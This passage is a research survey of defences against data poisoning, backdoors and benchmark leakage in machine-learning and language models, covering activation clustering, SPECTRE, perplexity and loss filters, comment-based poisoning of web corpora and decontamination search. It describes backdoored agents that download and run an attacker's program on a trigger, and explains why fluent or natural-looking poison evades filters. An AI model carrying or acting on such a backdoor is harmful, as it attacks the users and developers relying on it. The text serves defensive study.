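The defence discards a lot of clean data. The defender has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned pictures, and the procedure removes one and a half times that many from every class, since any of the ten could be the target. With a limit of 250, it removes 3,750 pictures to catch 250, a precision of 6.7% at best. Removing them did little harm to the model, whose accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed between 92% and 93%, but such low precision makes the procedure a poor basis for accusing anybody of poisoning.

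### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) also uses a network's activations, but in a different way. Suppose a network has learned to classify any stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed-limit sign. It gives real speed-limit signs the same label, but based on different features, so the activations should differ between the two.

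The defender saves the last hidden layer's activations for each training record, groups them by label, and compresses each record's activations to ten numbers. The k-means algorithm then splits the records under each label into two clusters. It starts with two centres, assigns each record to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its records, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

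K-means always produces two clusters, even if the class is clean, so the defender must also determine whether either cluster is poison. One way is to compare their sizes. In these experiments, clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while a class with 15% poison usually split 85 to 15. Another test, which takes more computation, is to retrain the network without a cluster and see how the new network classifies the removed records. If it classifies most of the records labeled as speed limits as stop signs, the labels were probably false. Chen and colleagues found this test the most reliable.

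On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with 10% of each class poisoned, the clusters separated clean from poisoned records with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. Accuracy was 100% on traffic signs and on film reviews, where the poison was positive reviews with a made-up signature and a negative label. The researchers listed typical words for each cluster so that a person could check the result. For the smaller cluster of "negative" reviews, the list included the signature, "good" and "fun".

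### SPECTRE

The spectral score works only when the poison stands out along the direction of greatest variance. Suppose the clean records are at (−10, 1), (−5, −1), (0, 0), (5, −1) and (10, 1), and the poisoned one is at (0, 6). The poisoned record is well above the rest, but the clean records are spread so widely from left to right that the direction of greatest variance is horizontal. The poisoned record scores 0, and the clean records at either end score 100. Removing the highest-scoring records would delete clean data and leave the poison.

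Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that this happens in real networks. They proposed correcting it by whitening, which means rescaling the data so that clean records vary equally in all directions. In the example, the clean records have a variance of 50 horizontally and 0.8 vertically. Dividing each coordinate by the square root of that variance makes vertical the direction of greatest variance across all records. The poisoned record then scores 45, and no clean record scores more than 1.25.

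That calculation used the mean and variance of the clean records, which a real defender doesn't know. An ordinary estimate from the whole dataset would include the poison, which inflates the variance in the direction where it stands out. SPECTRE therefore uses robust statistical methods, which can estimate the mean and covariance of the majority when a minority of the data is corrupt. In thousands of dimensions, these methods need more records than are usually available, so the software first reduces the activations to fewer dimensions. In one test with 250 poisoned pictures, the defense removed 131 of them without whitening, 203 with ordinary whitening and 249 with robust whitening.

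SPECTRE also changes the final score, counting every direction but giving more weight to those with more variance. This is a compromise between two simpler scores. Scoring by the top direction alone can miss poison that varies in several ways, such as poison with two different triggers. Scoring by the squared length of the whitened vector covers all directions, but variation in the rest can obscure a faint signal in one of them. In one test with two triggers, 97 poisoned pictures remained after filtering by the top direction alone, 69 after filtering by squared length, and 30 after filtering by SPECTRE's score.

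Hayase and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10, with trucks labelled as deer and a single pixel as the trigger. The table gives the attack's success rate after each defence.

| Poisoned pictures | No defence | Spectral signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |

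With 125 poisoned pictures, the older defences removed clean pictures and left most of the poison in place, which made matters worse. The clustering column reports a variant of the 2018 method that removed a random selection from the suspicious cluster instead of all of it, so it is not quite a test of the original. Surprisingly, spectral signatures failed with 250 poisoned pictures, a number that Tran and colleagues had mostly handled well. The choice of classes, trigger or layer presumably affects the results a good deal.

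### Later tests

Researchers have since tried these methods on many other datasets and models, with mixed results. *PiDAn* (2022) reports that spectral signatures, set to discard the top 15% of records, removed less than half of the poison from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and less than 30% from a set of traffic sign images. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes clean sets of images that split into two clusters at least as neatly as poisoned ones did. SPECTRE has been studied less, but *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) found it unreliable on distilled datasets, small synthetic sets that stand in for larger ones. It worked on some of them, but its accuracy on another never exceeded 50%.

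Some of the failures come from poor settings. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested 28 configurations of the spectral method against nine attacks on models that summarise Python code. For six of the nine attacks, another configuration worked better than the usual one. In one case, the usual configuration left the attack's success rate at 100%, and a better one cut it to 4%. In another, no configuration got the success rate below 99%.

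The number of directions the score uses is an important setting. With 1% poison, attacks succeeded 11% of the time on average when the defence used ten or more directions, and 98% of the time when it used three or fewer. With more poison, fewer directions worked slightly better, but a defender does not normally know how much poison there is.

Large amounts of poison can be harder to find than small amounts. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, tested both 2018 methods on small chest X-rays and on CIFAR-10. Both worked well on the X-rays. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC of the spectral score fell from 0.93 with 1% of the whole dataset poisoned to 0.81 with 5% and 0.55, barely better than guessing, with 10%. Clustering found about 92% of the poison when 1% of the dataset was poisoned, 96% at 5%, and none at 10%.

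All the poison was in one class, so at the highest rate it made up half of that class. Tamang's software flagged a cluster only if it contained no more than 35% of its class, which probably explains why clustering found nothing. He doesn't explain why the spectral method failed, but it may have been because its formula assumes that the poison is a minority of the class. When half of the class is poisoned, the class average lies midway between the clean and the poisoned records, so both are equally far from it and get similar scores.

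He also ran the clustering detector on entirely clean data. On CIFAR-10 it flagged nothing in three runs out of five, and about 3% of the pictures in the other two. The runs differed only in their random starting points, and he could not explain why these changed the results.

Both 2018 methods are harder to apply to language models than to image classifiers. They examine data one label at a time, and web text has no labels. They also require the developer to train a model on the suspect data before cleaning it, which takes little compute for CIFAR-10 but a great deal for a large language model.

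### Unusual does not mean malicious

Each of these detectors works only if the quantity it measures separates violations from ordinary data. Perplexity filtering requires the violation to contain improbable text, and high-loss filtering requires it to be hard to learn. The spectral score requires a wide gap between two averages, and a classifier requires some combination of features that the labelled violations share and innocent records lack. LLM judges measure something less definite, but the problem must still be visible to a reader who applies the standard to the record.

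Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, confirmed that the assumption held in the activations of image classifiers for a wide range of published attacks. They then constructed backdoor poison for which it failed.

Unusual records may be harmless, even when a detector measures its chosen quantity perfectly. A poem, a page in a rare dialect and a list of chemical names can all have high perplexity, and if a developer discards them, the model may handle poetry, dialects and chemistry badly. Tamang suggests that the false alarms on clean pictures may come from near-duplicates or natural subgroups within a class.

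Malicious records may look ordinary. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias*, the poisoned answers had an average perplexity of 7.8, well below the 14.1 of the honest ones, because a language model had written them fluently. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) reports that a perplexity cut-off that caught 15% of its poisoned records also removed 18% of the clean ones, which is worse than choosing at random. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tried several other detectors on poisoned mathematics and coding questions, and the best had an F1 score (a kind of average of precision and detection rate) of only 0.378.

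Leakage and policy violations can be even harder to detect, because the record may not be unusual. A leaked test question or an article taken without its publisher's consent is often clear, correct and well written.

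## What does poisoned data look like to a detector?

A record is poisoned because of its creator's purpose, which no detector can observe. Detectors have to rely on side effects, such as a label that contradicts the text, a string that nobody would normally type, or a claim that suddenly appears on many websites. The main forms of poisoning leave different side effects, and some leave very few.

### Four forms of poison

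The simplest form of poisoned data is a flipped label, such as a genuine positive film review marked as negative. The review's text is unchanged, so its perplexity stays the same. A rule can catch the flip only if it has something to compare the label with, such as an older copy of the dataset or, for a mathematics problem, a program that checks the answer. A learned detector can look for records that contradict many similar ones, which should have high loss.

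A rare-trigger backdoor pairs a strange string with the behaviour the attacker wants. A rule can search for the string once someone knows it, and general rules about symbols or repetition may happen to catch a crude trigger. The string also raises a record's perplexity, but only slightly if the record is long. In a network trained on the data, the string may cause the poisoned records' activations to form a separate cluster.

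A natural-looking trigger is something that clean text also contains, such as a topic or a way of laying out a question. In one dataset from *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, the trigger is the topic of artificial intelligence, and every poisoned text about it is labeled "negative". Any rule that blocked this trigger would remove every text on the topic. The remaining evidence is that, across the whole dataset, the topic predicts the label better than it should.

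An attacker can poison data without a trigger by repeating a false claim. For example, they might spread many fluent statements that one carmaker is better than another, hoping the model will learn this opinion. Rules that remove duplicates catch exact copies but miss paraphrases. A learned detector needs either outside knowledge that the claim is false or a way to compare the many pages that make it.

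| Form of poison | What a rule can match | What a learned detector can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | A mismatch with a trusted copy or a checkable answer | High loss, or conflict with similar records |
| Rare trigger | The string itself, if known; odd symbols | High perplexity; a separate cluster of activations |
| Natural-looking trigger | Almost nothing | A topic or format that predicts the answer too well |
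| Repeated false claims | Exact or near copies; known bad addresses | Sudden agreement across many sources |

Ordinary quality filters respond weakly to poisoned data. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) paired each record in three published sets of poison with its clean original and ran both through copies of well-known data-cleaning pipelines. The survival rates of poisoned and clean records never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and the poisoned records sometimes survived more often. A rare word in poisoned film reviews lowered their survival rate by 3.4 points, but only because of a perplexity filter that the published pipelines leave out.

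### How many documents a backdoor needs

Researchers used to describe the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data. Larger models train on more data, so a fixed percentage would mean more poisoned documents, and attacks on the largest models looked impractical. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough.

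They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured the perplexity of the model's output and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens,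 or 0.00016%.

Smaller experiments gave similar results. In one, a partly trained model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share. In another, researchers fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

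These are simple behaviours, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic post-training. Continued training on clean data slowly weakened the language switch. The researchers put the 250 documents straight into the training data, so the figure counts documents that reached the model. Several hundred random tokens in a row should be about the easiest poison for a perplexity filter to find.

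Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned, and then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program. They tested two triggers, a rare string and any file path containing a certain company's name. Such paths could easily occur on that company's own computers.

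After all the clean post-training, the largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with the ordinary-looking trigger and 10.5% of those with the rare string. For the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the figures were 13.1% and 2.1%. Benchmark scores after pretraining were within a point of an unpoisoned model's, so a routine capability test would not have revealed the poisoning.

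Several of these results are discouraging for anyone who writes filters. The backdoor worked just as well on file paths that never appeared in the poison, so a blocklist of the exact paths would not cover it. Poison written as ordinary prose was also far more effective than poison laid out as conversations, whose formatting a rule could have matched. With the ordinary-looking trigger, the conversations achieved only 3.2%.

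However, this attack needed much more poison. When Hu and colleagues used the rare string and cut the poison from 0.1% of tokens (about 500,000 documents) to 2,500 documents, the success rate fell from 20.0% to 1.4% in single runs. Two hundred and fifty documents are therefore not always enough, and a backdoor that has to survive post-training and produce a particular action may need thousands or more. Attackers can also target the later stages directly. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, warn that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead to remote code execution by coding agents.

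The percentage of poisoned data still matters for cruder sabotage, such as random poison that makes a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied this kind of poison in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*. They found that the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ, roughly followed Δ = *C*ε*ᵃ*, where ε is the poisoned share of the data, and *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it trains. Other things being equal, a fixed number of bad documents therefore does less of this damage in a larger corpus. Backdoors probably aren't diluted in this way because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to correct what the model has learned about the trigger.

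Because an attack needs a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, poison becomes rarer as the corpus grows but remains just as effective. Suppose a detector catches 90% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. If a corpus of 10 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, the detector finds 225 of them and raises about 100,000 false alarms. In a corpus of a billion, it still finds 225 but raises about 10 million false alarms.

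Methods that look for patterns across the dataset also become less reliable when very few records are poisoned. The guarantee for spectral signatures requires clean and poisoned records to be about 24 standard deviations apart when 1% of records are poisoned. If only 0.00016% were poisoned, the same formula would require more than 1,900 standard deviations. The method may work with smaller gaps, but the guarantee is useless in practice when so few records are poisoned.

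The share of poison a filter must remove depends on how much the attacker can place. In the gibberish experiment, 100 documents failed and 250 succeeded, so removing 60% of the 250 would have left a number that failed. To get down to 100, a filter would have to remove 96% of 2,500 documents, or 99.6% of 25,000. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need near-perfect recall. That seems right for an attacker who can post easily and in bulk, but a mediocre filter could still stop one who can place only a few hundred documents.

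### Comments on other people's web pages

Public comment sections offer a cheap way to post in bulk. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment on somebody else's page would end up in a training set. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

*P*(included) = *P*(page has comments) × *P*(comment survives text extraction) × *P*(page passes the filters)

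= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%.

For the first factor, they scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid posting anything on real websites, they replaced comments in the saved copies with short questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. The software that extracts a page's main text kept 71.9% of the inserted text.

The last factor comes from the filters used for Olmo 3. Rules about length, symbols, repetition and web addresses passed 28.8% of the pages. The language filter, which requires the text to look like English, passed 40.4% of those, and a learned quality classifier passed 47.1% of the pages that remained. Together, the three steps passed 5.5% of the original pages.

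Only 7.2% of pages with their natural comments passed those filters. Used as a poison detector, the whole chain would have a detection rate of 94.5% and a false-positive rate of 92.8%, so it barely distinguishes poison from natural comments.

The filters evaluate whole documents, and a 37-word comment is usually a small part of one, so a bad comment can pass if the article is good, and even a harmless comment will be removed if the article is bad. Another experiment fits this explanation: Graf and colleagues had a language model revise its comments over several rounds, using the filters' results as feedback, and survival did not increase significantly.

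The 0.13% inclusion rate is higher than Wikipedia's share of the documents in Olmo 3's data, which is 0.067%. At that inclusion rate, an attacker would have to target roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, which the researchers consider feasible with automated posting.

The estimate may well be too high. The first factor counts every page with comments, but in a larger count, fewer than a quarter of such pages let people post without an account. Counting only those would reduce the final figure to about 0.03%. Some sites also have moderators or protections against automated posting that a saved page doesn't reveal. But the estimate covers just one developer's filters, and other developers' filters may be looser.

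The effect on finished models was modest. The researchers trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on claims that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, the largest model preferred the attacker's choice in 71.5% of tests, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Ordinary instruction tuning shrank the gap from 19 percentage points to 2.6. These planted opinions seem to fade much more than the backdoors in the command-line agents did, but the two experiments differ too much to compare directly.

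Attackers could not use advertisements to insert text into Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in it and found no text advertisements, because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's code, which this crawler doesn't do. Developers could also block comments mechanically, by removing them before extracting the text or by filtering them separately from the article. They could also compare successive crawls and flag pages where new user-submitted text has appeared. These rules work without recognising poison, but they would discard many useful discussions.

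### What rewriting removes

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it. This can destroy poison by accident, though it doesn't flag anything. Graf and colleagues took poisoned documents that had passed every filter and asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

Garbled text survived in 1.2% of documents, and text that repeated an instruction word for word survived in 1.0%. False claims that one thing was better than another survived in 65.3%. A fourth type of poison paired a trigger with harmful advice. The trigger survived in only 6.7% of documents, but the advice survived in 70.0%. Without the trigger, a record can no longer teach a hidden behaviour, but if the harmful advice remains, a developer would need another filter to remove the record.

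The BenchDoor experiments show the same pattern. When three language models paraphrased exam questions, rare tokens disappeared every time and invisible characters almost every time. A trigger based on how the answer options were formatted always survived, and one based on the topic of AI survived in at least 99.58% of examples. After training on the paraphrased questions, both triggers worked more than 99% of the time.

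Paraphrasing keeps a text's meaning and removes surface oddities, so it should help most against rare triggers and gibberish, which perplexity filters and symbol rules already have some chance of catching. It does much less against natural-looking triggers and false claims, which those filters and rules also miss.

### Poison already on the web

Researchers made all the poisoned data described so far. Zhang and colleagues also studied Poison Fountain, a service that generates faulty text and code that website owners who object to AI companies can serve to those companies' crawlers. Three annotators checked a sample of its output by hand and found that 66.5% of the code samples had at least one defect, such as broken logic or a call to a function that doesn't exist.

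The researchers ran the code through the cleaning pipeline of StarCoder2, a model that writes software. The pipeline passed 93.6% of the faulty code and 95.0% of ordinary GitHub code. Defects were nearly as common after filtering as before, at 65.2%, because the pipeline checks whether a file looks like normal source code rather than whether it works.

Poison Fountain's text also scored well on measures of text quality. Its median perplexity was 31, compared with 42 for FineWeb, a widely used collection of filtered web pages. A learned classifier that scores educational value rated it slightly above FineWeb. Another quality classifier accepted 42.6% of it but only 11.2% of ordinary English web pages.

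Complete text pipelines passed between 0.1% and 50.8% of the poison. Most rejections came from a rule that requires most words to contain a letter. That rule penalises technical documentation, which much of the poison imitates, and it rejected real documentation even more often than the poison. FineWeb's pipeline passed 13.0% of the poisoned text and 0.3% of real technical documentation.

LLM judges can read for meaning, but they have struggled to detect poisoned data. When Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the annotators' definitions of a defect, the models' agreement with the human labels was between 0.16 and 0.57 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators' agreement with one another was 0.92 on a similar scale. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes poison that can get past a judge even when the judge has a full description of the attack. Furukawa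 and Oprea tested filters on poison designed to extract private data, and most of the filters detected none of it.

A small amount of this material has already reached the datasets. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 14 documents from Poison Fountain's own address. Removing duplicates did not help, because the service writes a new text for every request, but it reduced 179 stored copies to 55 distinct documents on a site that served a small pool of generated pages under many addresses. The published version of FineWeb also contained one page of nonsense from Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages.

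One page in FineWeb is unlikely to do much harm, and Zhang and colleagues did not train any models on the output. But their results suggest a use for simple rules. Reddit users had disclosed the addresses of three of the sites whose output turned up in Common Crawl, and a blocklist built from their posts could have excluded those three without assessing the text. It would have missed the largest source, two sites run by the developer of Iocaine, another crawler trap. Those sites supplied 4,353 of the roughly 4,900 distinct documents the researchers found, and none of the posts they collected had disclosed either site. Such a blocklist would also miss ordinary websites that pass along Poison Fountain's output under their own names. To catch undisclosed sources like these, an AI developer would have to check the content, for example by running the code.

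### Poison that looks more ordinary than clean data

Poisoned data other than Poison Fountain also had low perplexity. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* concerns datasets that plant a backdoor while raising a model's benchmark scores, which gives developers a reason to use them. The poison combines natural-looking triggers with false answers. The researchers scored the inputs with GPT-2 and flagged those with the highest perplexity, allowing a false-positive rate of at most 5%. The last column of the table gives one minus the original AUROC, which is the AUROC the detector would have if it treated low perplexity as suspicious instead.

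| Dataset | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | AUROC | Detection rate | AUROC if reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 24.65 | 20.70 | 0.414 | 2.8% | 0.586 |
| TweetEval (sentiment of tweets) | 233.11 | 59.01 | 0.098 | 0% | 0.902 |
| FalseReject (harmless but sensitive requests) | 92.39 | 34.76 | 0.084 | 0% | 0.916 |

Flagging 5% of records at random would have caught about 5% of the poison, so the detector did worse than chance. It did detect a real difference between poisoned and clean records on two of the datasets, but it was designed to flag unusual records, and this poison looked more ordinary than the clean data.

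The paper suggests that filtering in the opposite direction may help. On TweetEval and FalseReject it probably would, but the reason may be specific to these datasets. The clean TweetEval records are real tweets, full of slang and odd spelling, while the poisoned ones came from a pool of generated text. A reversed test may therefore pick out smooth, machine-written prose, which many developers put into their training data on purpose. On MMLU, where the poisoned records were real exam questions with a small format change, the reversed AUROC is 0.586, not much better than guessing.

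After two rounds of fine-tuning on the poisoned data, the researchers ranked records by loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the answers. The AUROC was 0.029 on MMLU and 0.000 on the other two, so nearly every poisoned record had a lower loss than nearly every clean one. The poisoned answers were wrong but consistent, and "give this answer whenever the trigger appears" is much easier to learn than the subject matter of an exam. A filter that removed high-loss records would therefore delete the hardest clean questions and keep the poisoned records.

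Reversing this test would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. That is promising for fine-tuning data, where a developer can do a trial run. But poison made up between 2% and 10% of these datasets, which gave the model many chances to learn the pattern, and each result comes from a single run. In a pretraining corpus, 250 poisoned documents may not stand out in the same way. Low loss is also normal for standard legal notices, duplicated pages and easy questions.

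A developer also doesn't know in advance whether poisoned text will have high perplexity, as gibberish does, or low perplexity, as fluent propaganda may. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) reports that poisoned passages were more fluent than ordinary user posts, though it studied text that AI agents look up while answering questions, not training data. The difference in fluency was small, with every AUROC below 0.68.

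A detector could flag text with either unusually high or unusually low perplexity, splitting a 5% false-positive allowance into 2.5% at each end. This could catch some gibberish and some unusually smooth text, but the cut-off for each would be stricter. It would still miss most poison like that in MMLU, whose perplexity is close to that of the clean questions around it.

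## What does hidden leakage look like to a detector?

Hidden leakage is hard to detect from a record alone, because a test question is a leak only if someone will later use it to grade the model, and a customer's file is a leak only if the customer expected it to stay private. A detector therefore needs something to compare the record with, such as the benchmark's questions, the code that prepared the data, or the finished model's output.

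Ordinary test scores don't help much either. Developers tend to look for a fault when a score is disappointing, but leaked test questions raise the score, because a model can repeat an answer it has seen without being able to work it out. Mistakes in the code that prepares the data can also raise scores by letting the test records influence what the model learns. Confidential data in the training set may not change the scores at all, because benchmarks test whether the model's answers are right, not whether it can recite private information such as somebody's medical history.

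### Searching for the exact words of a test

Most developers look for leaked test questions with a rule. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open language models, uses one such rule. Software records every run of eight tokens in the benchmark questions, looks for the same runs in each training document, and extends any match token by token. At most 0.026% of the documents in any training set matched. Even that small a share of a large corpus could cover every question in a benchmark, which may have only a few hundred. *K2-Horizon* also acknowledges that the search misses paraphrased or translated questions.

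Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, used a similar rule to measure how much test material is on the web. They take every 50-character substring of a test question, starting a new one at each word, and calculate

η = (substrings that occur somewhere in the corpus) / (all the question's substrings).

They call a question clean if η is below 20%, dirty if it is 80% or more, and suspicious in between.

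GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, has a question about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, and the model has to calculate her daily income. The question is 280 characters long and has 43 of these substrings. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives a paraphrase that begins "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day" and keeps all the numbers. The table shows how the rule would label the question if the corpus contained only one version of it.

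| Version in the corpus | Substrings found | η | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 43 of 43 | 100% | Dirty |
| Copy with "three" written as "3" | 33 of 43 | 77% | Suspicious |
| Paraphrase | 0 of 43 | 0% | Clean |

The longest passage that the original and the paraphrase share is "muffins for her friends", which is 25 characters with the spaces around it. The rule therefore matches nothing, although a model could learn the answer equally well from either version. Changing even one word breaks ten substrings, because each word belongs to several of them.

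Xu and colleagues built a compressed index that makes 46 terabytes of text searchable in seconds. They used it to apply the measure to 24 benchmarks and found substantial contamination in 12. The table gives the share of dirty questions for some of these benchmarks in three corpora: the Pile (text up to 2020), DCLM-baseline (filtered web pages up to 2022) and the January 2025 edition of Common Crawl.

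| Benchmark | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | Common Crawl, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2.8% | 40.1% | 2.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4% | 32.6% | 11.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 13.2% | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

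The older benchmarks had spread widely by 2022, and newer ones were starting to appear by 2025, though 10% of AIME is only three questions. The filtered corpus was often more contaminated than the raw crawl. Xu and colleagues attribute this to its size and the decade of crawls it draws on. Quality filters may also contribute, because they tend to keep tidy, informative text such as exam questions.

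A language model then sorted the dirty questions by what the matching page contained. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% of them appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format, 10.9% appeared without the answer, and 1% were false matches. One false match was the question "Where do you buy vegetables?", which also occurred in an unrelated piece of dialogue. The figures for SQuAD are harder to interpret because, for reading tests, the researchers searched for the passage instead of the questions about it, and a passage can appear on many web pages even if nobody has leaked the test.

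These rates describe public corpora. They don't establish that any particular model trained on the questions, since its developer may have removed them first. But the search found only exact, case-sensitive matches, so it missed every reworded copy.

### Embedding search followed by a judge

Reworded copies can raise a score almost as much as exact ones. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, on a rephrased version of MMLU's test questions, and its score rose from 54.8% to 85.9%. On GSM8K it rose from 28.7% to 95.3%. The model went through the MMLU questions 16 times, which is much more exposure than an accident would normally cause, but the results show that a search for exact words can miss data that makes the test meaningless.

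Their remedy, the LLM decontaminator, was an early example of a design others have since adopted. For each test question, it compares embeddings to find the *k* most similar training records. GPT-4 then compares the question with each of those records and judges whether one is a rewording of the other. The embedding search makes this practical by reducing the number of pairs GPT-4 has to judge. Checking all of CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 machine-written programming exercises, against HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, would require judging about 3.3 million pairs. With *k* set to 1, GPT-4 had to judge only 164. It found that CodeAlpaca contained rewordings of 21 HumanEval problems, or 12.8% of the test.

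To compare methods, Yang and colleagues made pairs of questions from three MMLU subjects. Half the pairs were true matches and half were random. The table gives the F1 scores for US history. The 10-gram method flags pairs that share a run of ten words, and the embedding methods flag pairs with a similarity above 0.5.

| Method | Exact copies | Rephrased in English | Translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
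| 10-gram overlap | 0.816 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings (Multi-QA) | 0.980 | 0.805 | 0 |
| Embeddings (multilingual) | 0.990 | 0.111 | 0.985 |
| LLM decontaminator | 1 | 0.970 | 0.980 |

The zeros for word overlap are less informative than they look, because the rephrasing procedure retried whenever an overlap check caught the rephrased question. Word overlap also raised false alarms. For example, it matched two algebra questions about different theorems because they had the same four answer options.

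Embeddings capture meaning better, but it's hard to choose a cut-off. At 0.8, the search would correctly identify rephrased algebra questions but miss many rephrased sociology questions. At 0.4, it would flag many algebra questions that aren't rephrased, because algebra questions tend to resemble one another. Having a language model read the candidates avoids the need for a single cut-off. The model's scores here are probably higher than they would be in real use, because two random history questions are easy to tell apart. In real use, the model would read the most similar records in the corpus, few of which may be true matches.

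It is also unclear what should count as a match. Yang and colleagues point to two GSM8K questions, one in the training set and one in the test set, with the same structure but different names and numbers. They leave open whether this is contamination. *What Should We Remove?* (2026), which evaluates decontamination for reinforcement learning data, uses a pipeline that handles such pairs explicitly. The pipeline checks for exact matches, then overlapping words, then similar embeddings, and sends some of the candidates to an LLM judge. The judge chooses one of four labels: the same question, a question that subsumes the test question, a variant, or a different question. The first two labels count as contamination.

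### Near-copies that decontamination leaves behind

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, applied the same two-step design to Olmo 3, whose training data is public. They embedded all of its post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data. For each test problem, they then asked a Gemini model to check up to 100 candidates from each of five datasets for semantic duplicates, which are training items that could teach a model everything it needs to solve the problem, however different the wording.

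The search found duplicates of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and of 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several published decontamination methods on the duplicate pairs. No single method removed more than 6.5% of the pairs, and all the methods together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. Olmo 3's developers had already decontaminated some of this data, so the easiest matches were probably gone. Even so, finding nothing with the standard check doesn't show that the data is free of test material.

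On 190 pairs that the researchers labelled by hand, the judge recognised at least 96% of the exact or equivalent duplicates and wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates. It did worse when the training item covered a broader problem than the test item, missing 30.4% of such pairs for CodeForces.

Some people will object that this definition is too broad. One MBPP exercise is to flatten a nested list, which any decent collection of Python code will include, and a programmer who has practised on similar exercises hasn't cheated. The overlap matters if the score no longer predicts performance on new problems. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned three models on ordinary data mixed with reworded problems from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. They used only half of MuSR, with four rewordings of each problem in 10,000 training examples, which was their estimate of the natural rate for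 MBPP.

After ten passes, the models scored between 9.9 and 11.4 percentage points higher than uncontaminated ones on the other half of MuSR, whose problems they had never seen in any form. On a related detective-story benchmark, Olmo 3 didn't improve and one of the others improved modestly. Olmo 3's lack of improvement is weak evidence, because it was close to guessing on the detective stories to begin with. Part of its lead on MuSR also came from the uncontaminated model getting worse. If the result holds, it undermines the natural method of looking for leaks by comparing a model's scores on questions that were in its training data with its scores on questions that were not, because both scores would rise together.

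Simple matching can still catch some leakage. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data also contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles that the model's developers used as a benchmark. Searching the data for the exact text of those puzzles should have found the copies. The developers have since corrected the error.

### Testing a model whose training data is secret

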